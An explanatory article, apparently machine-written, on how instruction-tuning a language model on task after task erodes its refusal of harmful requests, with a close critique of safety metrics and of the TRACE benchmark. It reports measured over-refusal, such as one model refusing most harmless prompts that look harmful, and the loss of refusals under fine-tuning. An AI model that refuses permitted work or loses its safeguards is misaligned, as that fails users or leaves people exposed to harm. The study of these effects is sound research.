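# Safety retention when a language model is instruction-tuned on one task after another

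## How training on new tasks can remove safety behaviour

Safety retention is how much of a language model's safe behaviour, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests, remains after further training. Before releasing a model, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. They or their customers often then train it further on a more specific task, such as writing in one programming language or summarising in German. Each round changes the same weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, and even a round unrelated to safety can weaken the refusals. Most research on the problem uses open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and sequences of only a few tasks, so it is weaker evidence about the much larger commercial systems of 2026.

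### Instruction tuning, safety training and LoRA

*Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of these models into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In instruction tuning, it learns from pairs of an instruction and a good answer, so that it does what a user asks instead of continuing the text. In alignment, people score its answers, and further training moves it towards the kind they prefer.

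Developers train models to be safe with the same algorithms they use for other behaviour: instruction tuning on example refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly) or direct preference optimization (DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). The data roughly resemble the set that Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used in *Unforgotten Safety* to make pre-trained models safe, which had 5,000 harmful prompts with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with proper answers. The harmless prompts are included to prevent over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

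Later training can adjust every weight in the model, but training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes less memory and compute. A model's layers consist largely of large weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. B and A share an inner dimension r, called the rank. For a matrix with n_in columns and n_out rows, the adapter has r × (n_in + n_out) trainable numbers, compared with n_in × n_out in the full matrix.

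*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a matrix width of 4,096 and an adapter rank of 8. At those sizes, the full matrix has 16,777,216 entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The saving grows with the width of the matrix. In *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

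A small adapter can still have a large effect. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can shift every entry of W. The low rank only limits the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) state in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that LoRA does not guarantee that safety survives. In their experiments, they add each finished adapter to the weights before training the next one. The checkpoint (the saved model) after task k therefore contains the starting weights plus k adapters, and training on the second task starts with any damage the first adapter caused.

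### Learning one task after another

Continual instruction tuning means fine-tuning one model on a sequence of instruction-and-answer tasks. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) formally defined the problem in *CITB*. Tasks t₁ to t_T arrive in order, each with a written instruction and its own training, validation and test examples. When the model trains on one task, the training data from earlier tasks are no longer available, except perhaps for a small memory of stored examples. The aim is for the final model to perform well on the whole sequence, including the tasks it learned first.

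The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. It happens because the current task's loss contains no term for earlier tasks. Each training step changes the weights θ by −η g_new, where η is a small step size and g_new is the gradient of the current task's loss. To a first approximation, this changes an earlier task's loss by −η (g_old · g_new), where g_old is the gradient of that earlier loss. Performance on the earlier task therefore improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, gets worse if they oppose each other, and stays about the same if they are orthogonal.

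A model that has just finished learning the old task sits near a minimum of its loss, where g_old is close to zero, so most of the increase in the old loss comes from the second-order term of the approximation. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) write this increase as about ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, where Δθ is the total change in the weights during the new task and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. This is at most ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖², where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of H. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves around the point where training on the new task began.

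Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting completely, but the model then learns nothing new. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, on harmless Python problems. With no protection against forgetting, the model answered 46.4% of harmful test requests and solved 20.7% of a standard set of programming problems. With a penalty on changes to important weights, it answered only 8.7% of the harmful requests, but it solved just 8.5% of the programming problems, losing much of the benefit of the fine-tuning.

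### Safety as the first task

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models became less safe, even though the users in this scenario intend no harm. Qi and colleagues gave two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it would any earlier task, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training on thousands of examples of willing answers makes the model more compliant.

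Alssum and colleagues formalised the forgetting explanation by treating safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. If θ_safe is the model after safety training and θ* the model after training on the customer's data, the goal is to learn the customer's task while keeping L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe), where L_safe is the loss on the safety data. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the customer's loss, so nothing in it enforces that condition. This argument applies even when the customer's data are harmless. Harmful examples add a separate problem because they directly teach the opposite of the safety training. The same pattern extends to longer sequences of tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that models ended less safe than they began in all six orderings of three harmless tasks.

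Ung and colleagues tested whether a model forgets safety tasks more easily than capability tasks. They paired each of three capability tasks (school science and common-sense questions) with each of three safety tasks (labelling toxic statements, answering questions that probe social bias, and responding gracefully in conversations that have turned unsafe), using the same number of examples for every task. They trained the pre-trained Llama-2-7B on each pair in both orders. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the safety task when it came first than of the capability task when that came first. For example, training on science questions after bias questions lowered accuracy on the bias questions by 43 points, while the reverse order lowered accuracy on the science questions by one point.

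Their explanation uses the curvature term above. On two of the three safety tasks, the model settled into a sharper minimum than on the capability tasks, and sharpness predicted forgetting well (R² of 0.85). The result supports treating safety as the task that most needs protection, but it is indirect evidence about refusals. The big losses were on the two safety tasks that involved multiple-choice questions or labelling. The conversational task, the closest of the three to what a deployed chatbot does, lost 1 to 4 points.

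In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same framework in reverse, treating safety training as the later task that can reduce general skill. Developers call this loss the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that interference between gradients explains only part of it, since poor data or badly calibrated refusals can also reduce skill. Interference may likewise explain only part of the loss of safety, for which Qi and colleagues' second explanation remains open.

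### Where the analogy is loose

Forgetting is a good comparison for how safety behaviour is lost, but a weaker one for what the model has to retain. A task in continual instruction tuning has its own instruction and test set, and a model that still scores well on that test set has kept the task. Refusal applies across tasks. A harmful request can arrive as a coding problem, in German or as a homework question, and the model has to refuse it while still helping with ordinary coding, German and homework. This undermines one standard remedy for forgetting, which is to train a separate adapter for each task and switch to the matching one, because the input doesn't reliably show when the safety adapter is needed.

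The original safety data are also usually unavailable during later tuning. Developers do the safety training, but as Ung and colleagues point out, outside parties often do the later tuning on weights they have downloaded. Alssum and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a fine-tuning service, in which one company runs both stages and still has its safety data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, which an outsider could get. These prompts are not the developer's own data, and they may miss kinds of refusal that the developer taught.

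Forgetting research takes the model's earlier performance as the standard. But a safety-trained model may already answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and a method that faithfully reproduces its behaviour will reproduce those faults too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado make this point central to their design. Making the model safer than it was can also go too far, unlike raising its accuracy on science questions, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer but is useless. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made models reject harmless queries.

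Sun and colleagues note that most older work on continual learning assumes that the data change from task to task while the type of loss stays the same, as in a series of classification problems. A language model, however, may learn safety through DPO or RLHF and then learn its next task by imitating example answers. The two stages use losses with differently shaped gradients, so a method built for one type of loss may protect safety less well than its earlier results suggest.

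### Families of protective method

Surveys such as *Beyond Static Models* (2026) sort continual-learning methods into rehearsal, regularization and architecture. For safety retention a slightly different grouping is more useful:

- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of the old behaviour into the training data for the new task. A relative of replay, logit distillation, trains the model to reproduce an earlier model's raw output scores (its logits) on those examples.
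- Penalties on weight change add a term to the loss that grows as weights leave their old values. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, charges more for moving the weights to which the old task is most sensitive.
- Orthogonal-subspace methods confine new learning to directions at right angles to those that matter for earlier tasks. Some project every gradient in this way, while O-LoRA freezes the old adapters and learns each new task in a subspace orthogonal to theirs.
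- Model merging happens after training and combines the weights of models from different stages. MagMax, for instance, keeps for each weight whichever task's change was largest.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) stores old examples, as replay does, but uses them only to work out which part of a new gradient to remove.

### The benchmarks that came first

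The early benchmarks of continual instruction tuning could not have detected a loss of safety. *ConTinTin* (Yin, Li and Xiong, 2022) arranged 61 language tasks into random sequences and had a model learn most of them one at a time from their written instructions. It measured how later tasks affected earlier ones, and the reverse, using ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's output. With plain sequential training, the model's score fell by an average of 9.5 points on tasks it had learned 40 steps before, with a spread of almost 20 points between runs.

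CITB, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, used streams of 19 and 38 tasks and the same score. It also retested the tasks from the model's initial instruction tuning and 119 tasks the model had never trained on. Forgetting looked fairly mild. On the shorter stream, training on each task in turn with no safeguard finished with an average of 35.7, against 34.5 for elastic weight consolidation and 40.4 for replay with 50 stored examples per task. Detailed instructions greatly reduced forgetting. On the longer stream, earlier tasks lost 2.8 points on average when the instructions included a definition and two worked examples, and 30.3 points when the model saw only a task's identifying code.

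Those experiments did not test refusals. They used T5-small, which had no safety training to lose. The most closely related task in the longer sequence was detecting toxic language, which requires the model to label text but never to decline a request. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier benchmarks for scoring mainly the tasks in the sequence, and built one that also measures how safety, instruction following and general ability change from the starting model.

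## What to test after each task, and how to score it

To measure safety retention, researchers test the starting model before any further training, then repeat the same tests on the checkpoint after every task. A full round of testing covers five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Typical test material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the sequence | Held-out examples from each task learned so far | Accuracy, or similarity to a reference answer |
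| General skills | Exam questions, arithmetic problems, reading questions | Accuracy |
| Instruction following | Everyday requests, such as drafting an email | A judge's preference between two models' answers |
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, AdvBench | Attack success rate (lower is safer) |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | XSTest, OR-Bench | Over-refusal rate (lower is better) |

Studies often run only some of these tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested every checkpoint on the same set of harmful requests but measured over-refusal only in the starting and final models. Their results show how much over-refusal changed over the whole sequence, but not which task caused the change.

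### Scores on the tasks in the sequence

Let R(t, i) be the model's score on task i after it has trained on tasks 1 to t. R(0, i) is then the starting model's score. Wang and colleagues summarise a sequence with two numbers:

OP_t = (1/t) × Σ R(t, i), summed over i = 1 to t

BWT_t = (1/(t − 1)) × Σ [R(t, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to t − 1

Overall performance (OP) is the model's average score across all tasks so far. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in its score on each earlier task since just after it learned that task. BWT excludes the newest task because the model hasn't been trained on anything since.

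The forgetting formula printed in *TRACE* divides by t, the number of tasks, but the reported results match division by t − 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost a total of 57.8 points on the first seven of the benchmark's eight tasks. Dividing by seven gives the reported −8.3, while dividing by eight would give −7.2. With three tasks, dividing by t would understate forgetting by a third. The sign also needs checking, because *TRACE* gives the same loss as −8.3% in one table and 8.3% in another.

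Some studies also report a forgetting measure, the drop from a task's best score to its final score. This drop is larger than the loss measured by backward transfer when the task's score improves during later training and then falls.

Both formulas average scores that may be in different units. TRACE scores multiple-choice tasks by accuracy, code completion by edit similarity, and the German task by SARI, a text simplification metric based on which words the model kept, added and deleted. Llama-2-7B-Chat finished at about 41 on the German task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado scored the same dataset with ROUGE-L, and their models finished at about 22 to 24. Because the metrics differ, the gap doesn't show which models wrote better German.

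### Why backward transfer cannot detect lost safety

Backward transfer compares the model's later score on each task in the sequence with R(i, i), its score just after learning that task. The model learned to refuse harmful requests before the sequence began, so refusal has no R(i, i), and backward transfer does not change if the model stops refusing.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without safety protection, on general instructions, then maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The model answered 3.2% of harmful requests before this training and an average of 44.2% over the four checkpoints. Backward transfer was +0.2, which on its own would suggest that the training did no damage.

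Backward transfer and attack success rate can rank methods in opposite orders. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the orthogonal-subspace method O-LoRA had much worse backward transfer than unprotected training (−8.8 against −1.7), but its average attack success rate was less than half as high (16.5% against 36.7%).

### Measuring change from the starting model

Wang and colleagues' three deltas solve this problem by comparing every checkpoint with the starting model. For a set of M general-skill tests, the General Ability Delta after task t is:

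ΔG_t = (1/M) × Σ [R_G(t, i) − R_G(0, i)], summed over i = 1 to M

The Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta have the same form but use instruction-following tests and safety tests, respectively, instead of the general ones. A negative value means the model has got worse. Researchers who use attack success rate as the safety score need to reverse its sign, because a higher rate means a less safe model.

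Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat show how to calculate a delta, and also how it can mislead. They trained all the model's weights on the eight tasks in turn, with no protection:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 |
| GSM | Grade-school maths problems | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 |
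| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 |
| **Average** | | | | **−2.58** |

The model lost only 2.58 points on average, but it lost 87% of its accuracy on arithmetic. Gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ cancelled just over half of the total losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the TyDiQA gain came from the Chinese and German tasks in the sequence. If so, it reflects new learning rather than retention.

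The average can also favour the wrong method. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA adapters, the delta was −7.03, almost three times as bad as with full fine-tuning. Yet the LoRA model solved 14.71% of the arithmetic problems, four times as many as the fully fine-tuned model. Its largest loss was 17.12 points on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. A developer who needs arithmetic would choose differently from one who needs reading comprehension, so a study should report each task's change alongside the average.

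The way a test extracts answers also matters. For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. For GSM and BBH, it had to write out its reasoning and reach the right answer. Training on tasks with short answers and no reasoning may break the model's habit of writing out the steps while leaving much of its knowledge in place, and tests based on probabilities would miss that damage.

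### Comparing answers in pairs

Instruction following is hard to score against a reference answer because a task such as writing an email has many good answers. Wang and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 475 prompts, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first.

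After unprotected full fine-tuning, the trained model won 12% of the comparisons, tied 30% and lost 58%. Wang and colleagues use the win rate to approximate the Instruction Following Delta, but the win rate doesn't distinguish ties from losses. A model that wins 12% gets the same score whether it ties or loses the other 88%, although losing them would make it much worse than before. Subtracting losses from wins, which gives −46 percentage points here, accounts for this difference.

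Pairwise judging works less well for safety. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models' answers to 178 prompts asking for hateful content, and it could call a tie when both answers were equally harmful. A tie might mean that both models refused or that both complied. The verdicts give no absolute rate of harmful answers, so they can't be used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Prompts about hate speech also wouldn't reveal that a model had begun to help with malware.

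### Counting harmful answers

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It measures the absolute level of safety, not the change from an earlier model. It depends heavily on which requests researchers choose and on who, or what, labels the answers.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the same starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on four sets of requests. It gave harmful answers to 52.1% of requests from HarmBench, 43.1% from the toxic part of OR-Bench, 41.0% from JailbreakBench and 35.8% from AdvBench. Studies that use the same benchmark may also test different requests from it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only the 240 plain HarmBench requests that aren't about copyright. Bach and colleagues' version also includes requests that attackers have reworded or optimised to get past a model's refusals.

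The simplest way to label answers is to have a script search each one for keywords such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if it finds none. This works poorly for sequential fine-tuning, which changes how a model writes. A model that has just trained on German summaries may refuse in German or produce an irrelevant summary, and the script would count either as a harmful answer. If a model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, the script would count the answer as a refusal.

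Most recent work uses a judge model, which reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Judges also make mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used Meta's LlamaGuard in *SafeAnchor* and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, at 92.1% on their test prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a classifier trained on HarmBench answers and also applied it to the other three benchmarks. They did not have people check its labels, so its error rate on fine-tuned models is unknown.

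These errors matter most when the true rate is low. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's starting rate of 5.8% on HarmBench is 14 harmful answers out of 240. Sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 9.6%, before any mistakes by the judge. At that level, a difference of one or two percentage points between two protective methods is weak evidence that either is better. The large increases that unprotected training causes are much easier to trust.

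### Over-refusal and the starting point

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and calculating the share it refuses. XSTest contains 250 such requests. OR-Bench is larger and includes a hard subset, from which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado drew 500 requests. They used a separate model, WildGuard, to label each answer as a refusal or not.

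The two tests can disagree sharply about the same model:

| Starting model | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |

The two models look equally willing to help on XSTest, but Llama-3 refuses almost three-quarters of OR-Bench's harder prompts, all of which it should answer. Its attack success rate is low, but it is so cautious that many users would find it obstructive.

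Every later score has to be read against these starting points. An attack success rate of 45% at the end of a sequence would be about 7 points lower than Mistral's starting rate and about 39 points higher than Llama-3's. With perfect retention, Mistral would still answer half of the harmful requests, and Llama-3 would still refuse most of the hard harmless ones.

A study needs to report both over-refusal and attack success rate before and after training, because over-refusal can fall as safety does. After unprotected training on three tasks, Llama-3's over-refusal on the hard prompts dropped from 72.4% to an average of 12.3% while its attack success rate rose. Someone who looked only at over-refusal would call this an improvement. Changes in both rates should be given in percentage points, since ratios make any rise from a low starting rate look large.

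### Averaging several kinds of safety

Some studies reduce safety to one number. Guo and colleagues average three benchmarks:

Safety = [HarmBench refusal rate + TruthfulQA score + (100 − BBQ bias score)] / 3

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. Refusal makes up only a third of the composite score, so a 30-point fall in the refusal rate lowers the composite by 10 points if the other parts hold steady. A model that answered every harmful request could still score 66.7 out of 100 if it had perfect scores on the other parts.

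Guo and colleagues report only the average of the refusal, truthfulness and bias scores, so their results don't show how much each one changed. After three rounds of unprotected training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average fell from 91.4 to 43.6, a total fall of 143.4 points across the three scores. Refusal can account for at most 100 of those points, so truthfulness and bias together must have worsened by at least 43.4.

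Guo and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct a starting composite score of 88.7, the average of its scores for truthfulness, bias and refusal on HarmBench. Even if its truthfulness and bias scores were perfect, it must have refused at least 66.1% of the HarmBench requests. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, version 0.2 of the model answered 52.1% of the requests harmfully, so it refused at most 47.9%. The two teams may have used different model versions, prompts or judges, but the refusal rates could have been compared directly if Guo and colleagues had published theirs.

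Guo and colleagues also use the composite where their method should use a refusal rate. The method runs extra safety training when the refusal rate on a set of 200 harmful requests falls below 95% of its starting value. They calculate that threshold as 0.95 × 91.4, or 86.83, but 91.4 is the starting model's composite score. No part of the composite tests over-refusal, so a model that refuses every request gets full marks for refusal.

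### Reporting every checkpoint

A developer may release the model after any task in the sequence, so the intermediate checkpoints matter as much as the last one. In one sequence, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on science questions, then German summarisation, then code. The attack success rate rose from 52.1% before training to 65.4% after the first task and 72.9% after the second, then fell to 57.9% after the third. The sequence looks fairly mild if only the final rate is reported, but the three trained checkpoints average 65.4% and the worst is 72.9%.

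Ordinary task scores can swing even further. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 73.5% on classifying statements about monetary policy. Three tasks later, just after training on science questions, it scored zero, and after one more task it scored 59.5%. The recovery suggests that the model had kept the knowledge but picked up the wrong answer format. The fifth checkpoint, which scored zero, was still useless for the task.

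Bach and colleagues report averages over all four checkpoints and three training runs. The average is 44.2% for unprotected Llama-3.1 (standard deviation 22.5 points) and 23.3% for O-LoRA (standard deviation 28.0 points). They attribute these large spreads to differences between training stages, not to instability within a stage. The averages can't show whether safety was still falling when the sequence ended. A table with one row per checkpoint would show that, and readers could use it to calculate the final, average and worst values.

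### How close a model is to losing its safety

All of these tests measure the model's current state, but in a sequence of tasks it also matters how much more the weights can change before the model becomes unsafe. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced a score called VISAGE to measure this. The score builds on the finding that a safety-trained model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight values in which the model stays safe. Small random changes to the weights barely affect refusals, but refusals collapse abruptly once the weights leave the basin. General ability declines more gradually.

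To calculate VISAGE, researchers take the model's weights θ, pick a random direction d, and measure the attack success rate S(α) of the altered model θ + αd for various step sizes α between −a and a. The score is the average safety margin:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], over step sizes and directions

The VISAGE average excludes points where every attack succeeds. A higher score means the model stays safer when its weights change. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* tested four models with AdvBench attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%, and argued that VISAGE reveals differences in their risk after fine-tuning that these similar rates hide.

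Bach and colleagues define alignment drift as the starting model's VISAGE score minus the current model's. After fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of harmless instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, a drift of 21.5 points. Its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

VISAGE takes a lot of compute because every altered copy of the model has to answer the harmful requests again. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* averages three directions, while Bach and colleagues use 100. With 100 directions, ten step sizes and AdvBench's 520 requests, scoring one checkpoint would require 520,000 answers. Bach and colleagues also adjust the range a for each model, so their scores are better for following one model through a sequence of tasks than for comparing models.

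The labelling method matters here too, because a model whose weights have changed a great deal may write nonsense. A keyword list would count that as a successful attack, while a judge model would probably count it as harmless. VISAGE also differs from the fine-tuning it is meant to predict. It moves the weights in random directions, whereas fine-tuning moves them in directions set by the training data, which may lead out of the basin much sooner.

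## The TRACE benchmark and its results

Wang and colleagues published TRACE in October 2023, and researchers were still training models on its task sequence in 2026. It combined most of the tests described above. They concluded that training on eight ordinary tasks badly damaged arithmetic and instruction following but left safety largely unaffected. The evidence for the damage is strong, but the safety result comes from one narrow test that could have missed a large loss.

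### Tasks, models and training conditions

Wang and colleagues looked for datasets that were varied, hard for language models and new enough that the models had probably not trained on them. Many earlier benchmarks failed on novelty, because their datasets also appear in Flan, a large public collection of instruction-tuning data. In TRACE, the model learns eight tasks in a fixed order:

| Order | Task | What the model has to do |
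|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | Decide whether a Chinese social media post supports, opposes or is neutral towards something |
| 2 | FOMC | Classify a statement about monetary policy as dovish, hawkish or neutral |
| 3 | MeetingBank | Summarise a city council meeting |
| 4 | Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program |
| 5 | ScienceQA | Answer a school science question and give reasons |
| 6 | NumGLUE-cm | Solve a short arithmetic problem |
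| 7 | NumGLUE-ds | Solve a short arithmetic problem from a different set |
| 8 | 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article |

Each task has 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The five models had all been trained to follow instructions before the sequence began. They were Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna (a chatbot built on Llama 2), and Baichuan2-7B, from the Chinese company Baichuan.

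Wang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- Full fine-tuning updates all the weights on each task in turn, with no protection.
- LoRA trains only small adapters on each task in turn, also with no protection.
- Replay updates all the weights but mixes in 10% of the data from earlier tasks, along with examples from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen prompts and answers.
- In-context learning involves no training. The model sees six worked examples in its prompt.

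In-context learning is a useful reference point because it doesn't change the weights. The three training conditions are harder to compare with each other. LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning and made 40 passes through the data over the whole sequence, compared with 28 for full fine-tuning. Replay combined old task data with LIMA, and Wang and colleagues did not test the two separately.

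### Scores on the eight tasks

The table gives each model's average score over all eight tasks at the end of the sequence, with backward transfer in brackets:

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 38.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.7 (−8.3) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 43.4 (−15.4) |
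| LoRA | 12.7 (−45.7) | 28.0 (−36.5) | 33.4 (−23.7) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 43.8 (−9.0) |
| Replay | 55.5 (+2.6) | 56.6 (+0.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) | 56.9 (+0.6) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

Replay performed best for every model and produced no net forgetting. LoRA performed worse than prompting with six examples for all five models, and for Baichuan2 even full fine-tuning performed worse than prompting.

LoRA's score of 12.7 on Llama-2-7B-Chat is low largely because of the last task, German news. Before training on it, the model averaged 34.0 on the seven tasks it had learned. Afterwards it averaged 9.2 on them, with zero on ScienceQA and both arithmetic sets. Later papers report much better results for the same model using LoRA with no protection against forgetting. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (Zhou, Wu and Wei, 2025) lists a score of 34.3, and *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li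 and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.2 with the learning rate and number of passes that TRACE specifies. TRACE's LoRA result for this model therefore looks unusually bad, and it is weak evidence that LoRA causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

Results also depend on which task comes last. All five fully fine-tuned models showed the temporary collapse on FOMC after ScienceQA described earlier for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored between 0% and 3%, although four had scored above 65% one task earlier. Wang and colleagues also tried an order that ended with ScienceQA, which left Llama-2-7B-Chat no later training in which to recover. Its final overall score was 32.9, compared with 48.7 in the first order, and it scored zero on both FOMC and C-STANCE.

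ScienceQA teaches the model to explain its choice, while FOMC expects a bare letter. Zhang, Li and colleagues say TRACE scores FOMC by exact match with the reference answer, so a correct letter followed by a reason would score zero. This mismatch in format doesn't explain everything, since C-STANCE also expects a bare letter and still scored 43.5% after ScienceQA in the original order.

### Damage to general skills

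The loss of arithmetic was consistent across models. These are the scores on the grade-school maths test, GSM8K:

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.08 | 3.49 | 14.71 | 3.03 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 43.14 | 2.12 | 24.72 | 2.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.65 | 3.87 | 18.89 | 4.78 |
| Vicuna-13B | 36.09 | 2.81 | 22.14 | 3.11 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 33.21 | 4.25 | 22.74 | 8.19 |

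Wang and colleagues give Llama-2-13B-Chat's starting arithmetic score as 28.8% in the abstract and introduction but 43.14% in the results table and appendix. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because it matches their reported average change of −13.32 across the six general-skill tests, whereas 28.8% would give −10.9. The model therefore lost about 41 points on arithmetic, not the 27 that the abstract implies.

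Replay had the best task scores but preserved almost none of the models' grade-school arithmetic ability. LoRA usually had the worst task scores but kept at least half of that ability in every model. A developer who looked only at scores on the tasks in the sequence would choose replay and miss the loss of arithmetic. A loss of refusals could go unnoticed in the same way, because the sequence doesn't include them either.

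Under full fine-tuning, the 13B models lost more general ability than the 7B models. The General Ability Delta was −13.3 for Llama 13B and −2.6 for Llama 7B, and −9.3 for Vicuna-13B and −2.8 for Vicuna-7B. Two pairs of models are too few to show that larger models generally lose more, but the result is a reason to test larger systems. Two of the published LoRA averages also seem to have swapped digits. Averaging the individual test scores gives −5.31 for Vicuna-7B, not the published −5.13, and −6.81 for Vicuna-13B, not −6.18.

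Part of the damage is to the form of the answers. One BBH reasoning puzzle asks whether a person is telling the truth, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 92.4% before training, 4.4% after full fine-tuning, and 61.2% after training with replay. Because 4.4% is so far below chance, it suggests that the fully fine-tuned model had mostly stopped giving a yes or no that the scoring script could read.

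The gains in other languages, which Wang and colleagues credit to the Chinese and German tasks, may have a similar explanation. Llama-2-13B-Chat gained most in Korean, although no task in the sequence is in Korean. The share of its Korean answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 0.7% to 40.2%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much Korean from Chinese and German text. It more likely learned to give the short answers that score well on the test.

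### Instruction following and safety

Wang and colleagues ran their GPT-4 comparisons of both behaviours only for the two Llama-2 models.

Instruction following got worse under all three training methods, and most of all with LoRA. Replay helped very little. The model trained with replay lost 55% of the comparisons, while the model trained with full fine-tuning lost 58%. This is a poor result for replay because 300 of the 475 test prompts came from LIMA, which also supplied some of the replay data.

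GPT-4 rated most of the safety comparisons as ties, and Wang and colleagues concluded that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. A majority of ties does not establish this. Suppose the starting model refused all 178 requests for hateful content and the trained model complied with 71 of them. GPT-4 would rate the other 107 comparisons as ties because both models refused, so 60% of the verdicts would be ties even though the attack success rate had risen from zero to 40%.

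The win rate, which Wang and colleagues use to measure the Safety Delta, is even less informative here. No answer can be less harmful than a refusal, so a trained model can hardly ever beat a starting model that refuses everything. Its win rate would be close to zero whether it had kept its safety training or lost it, but its loss rate would differ between the two cases.

With 178 prompts, the test would have been reasonably sensitive to hate speech if it had counted harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to 178 requests probably has a true rate below about 1.7% on requests of that kind. The test also had no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it couldn't detect a change in over-refusal.

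The damage to the form of the models' answers could also have hidden a loss of safety. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge only which answer was less harmful. If a model responded to a hateful request with a stray letter or an irrelevant German sentence, its answer would be as harmless as a refusal, so the verdict would be a tie. The same model might give a harmful answer if a user rephrased the request or asked for something it could still write well.

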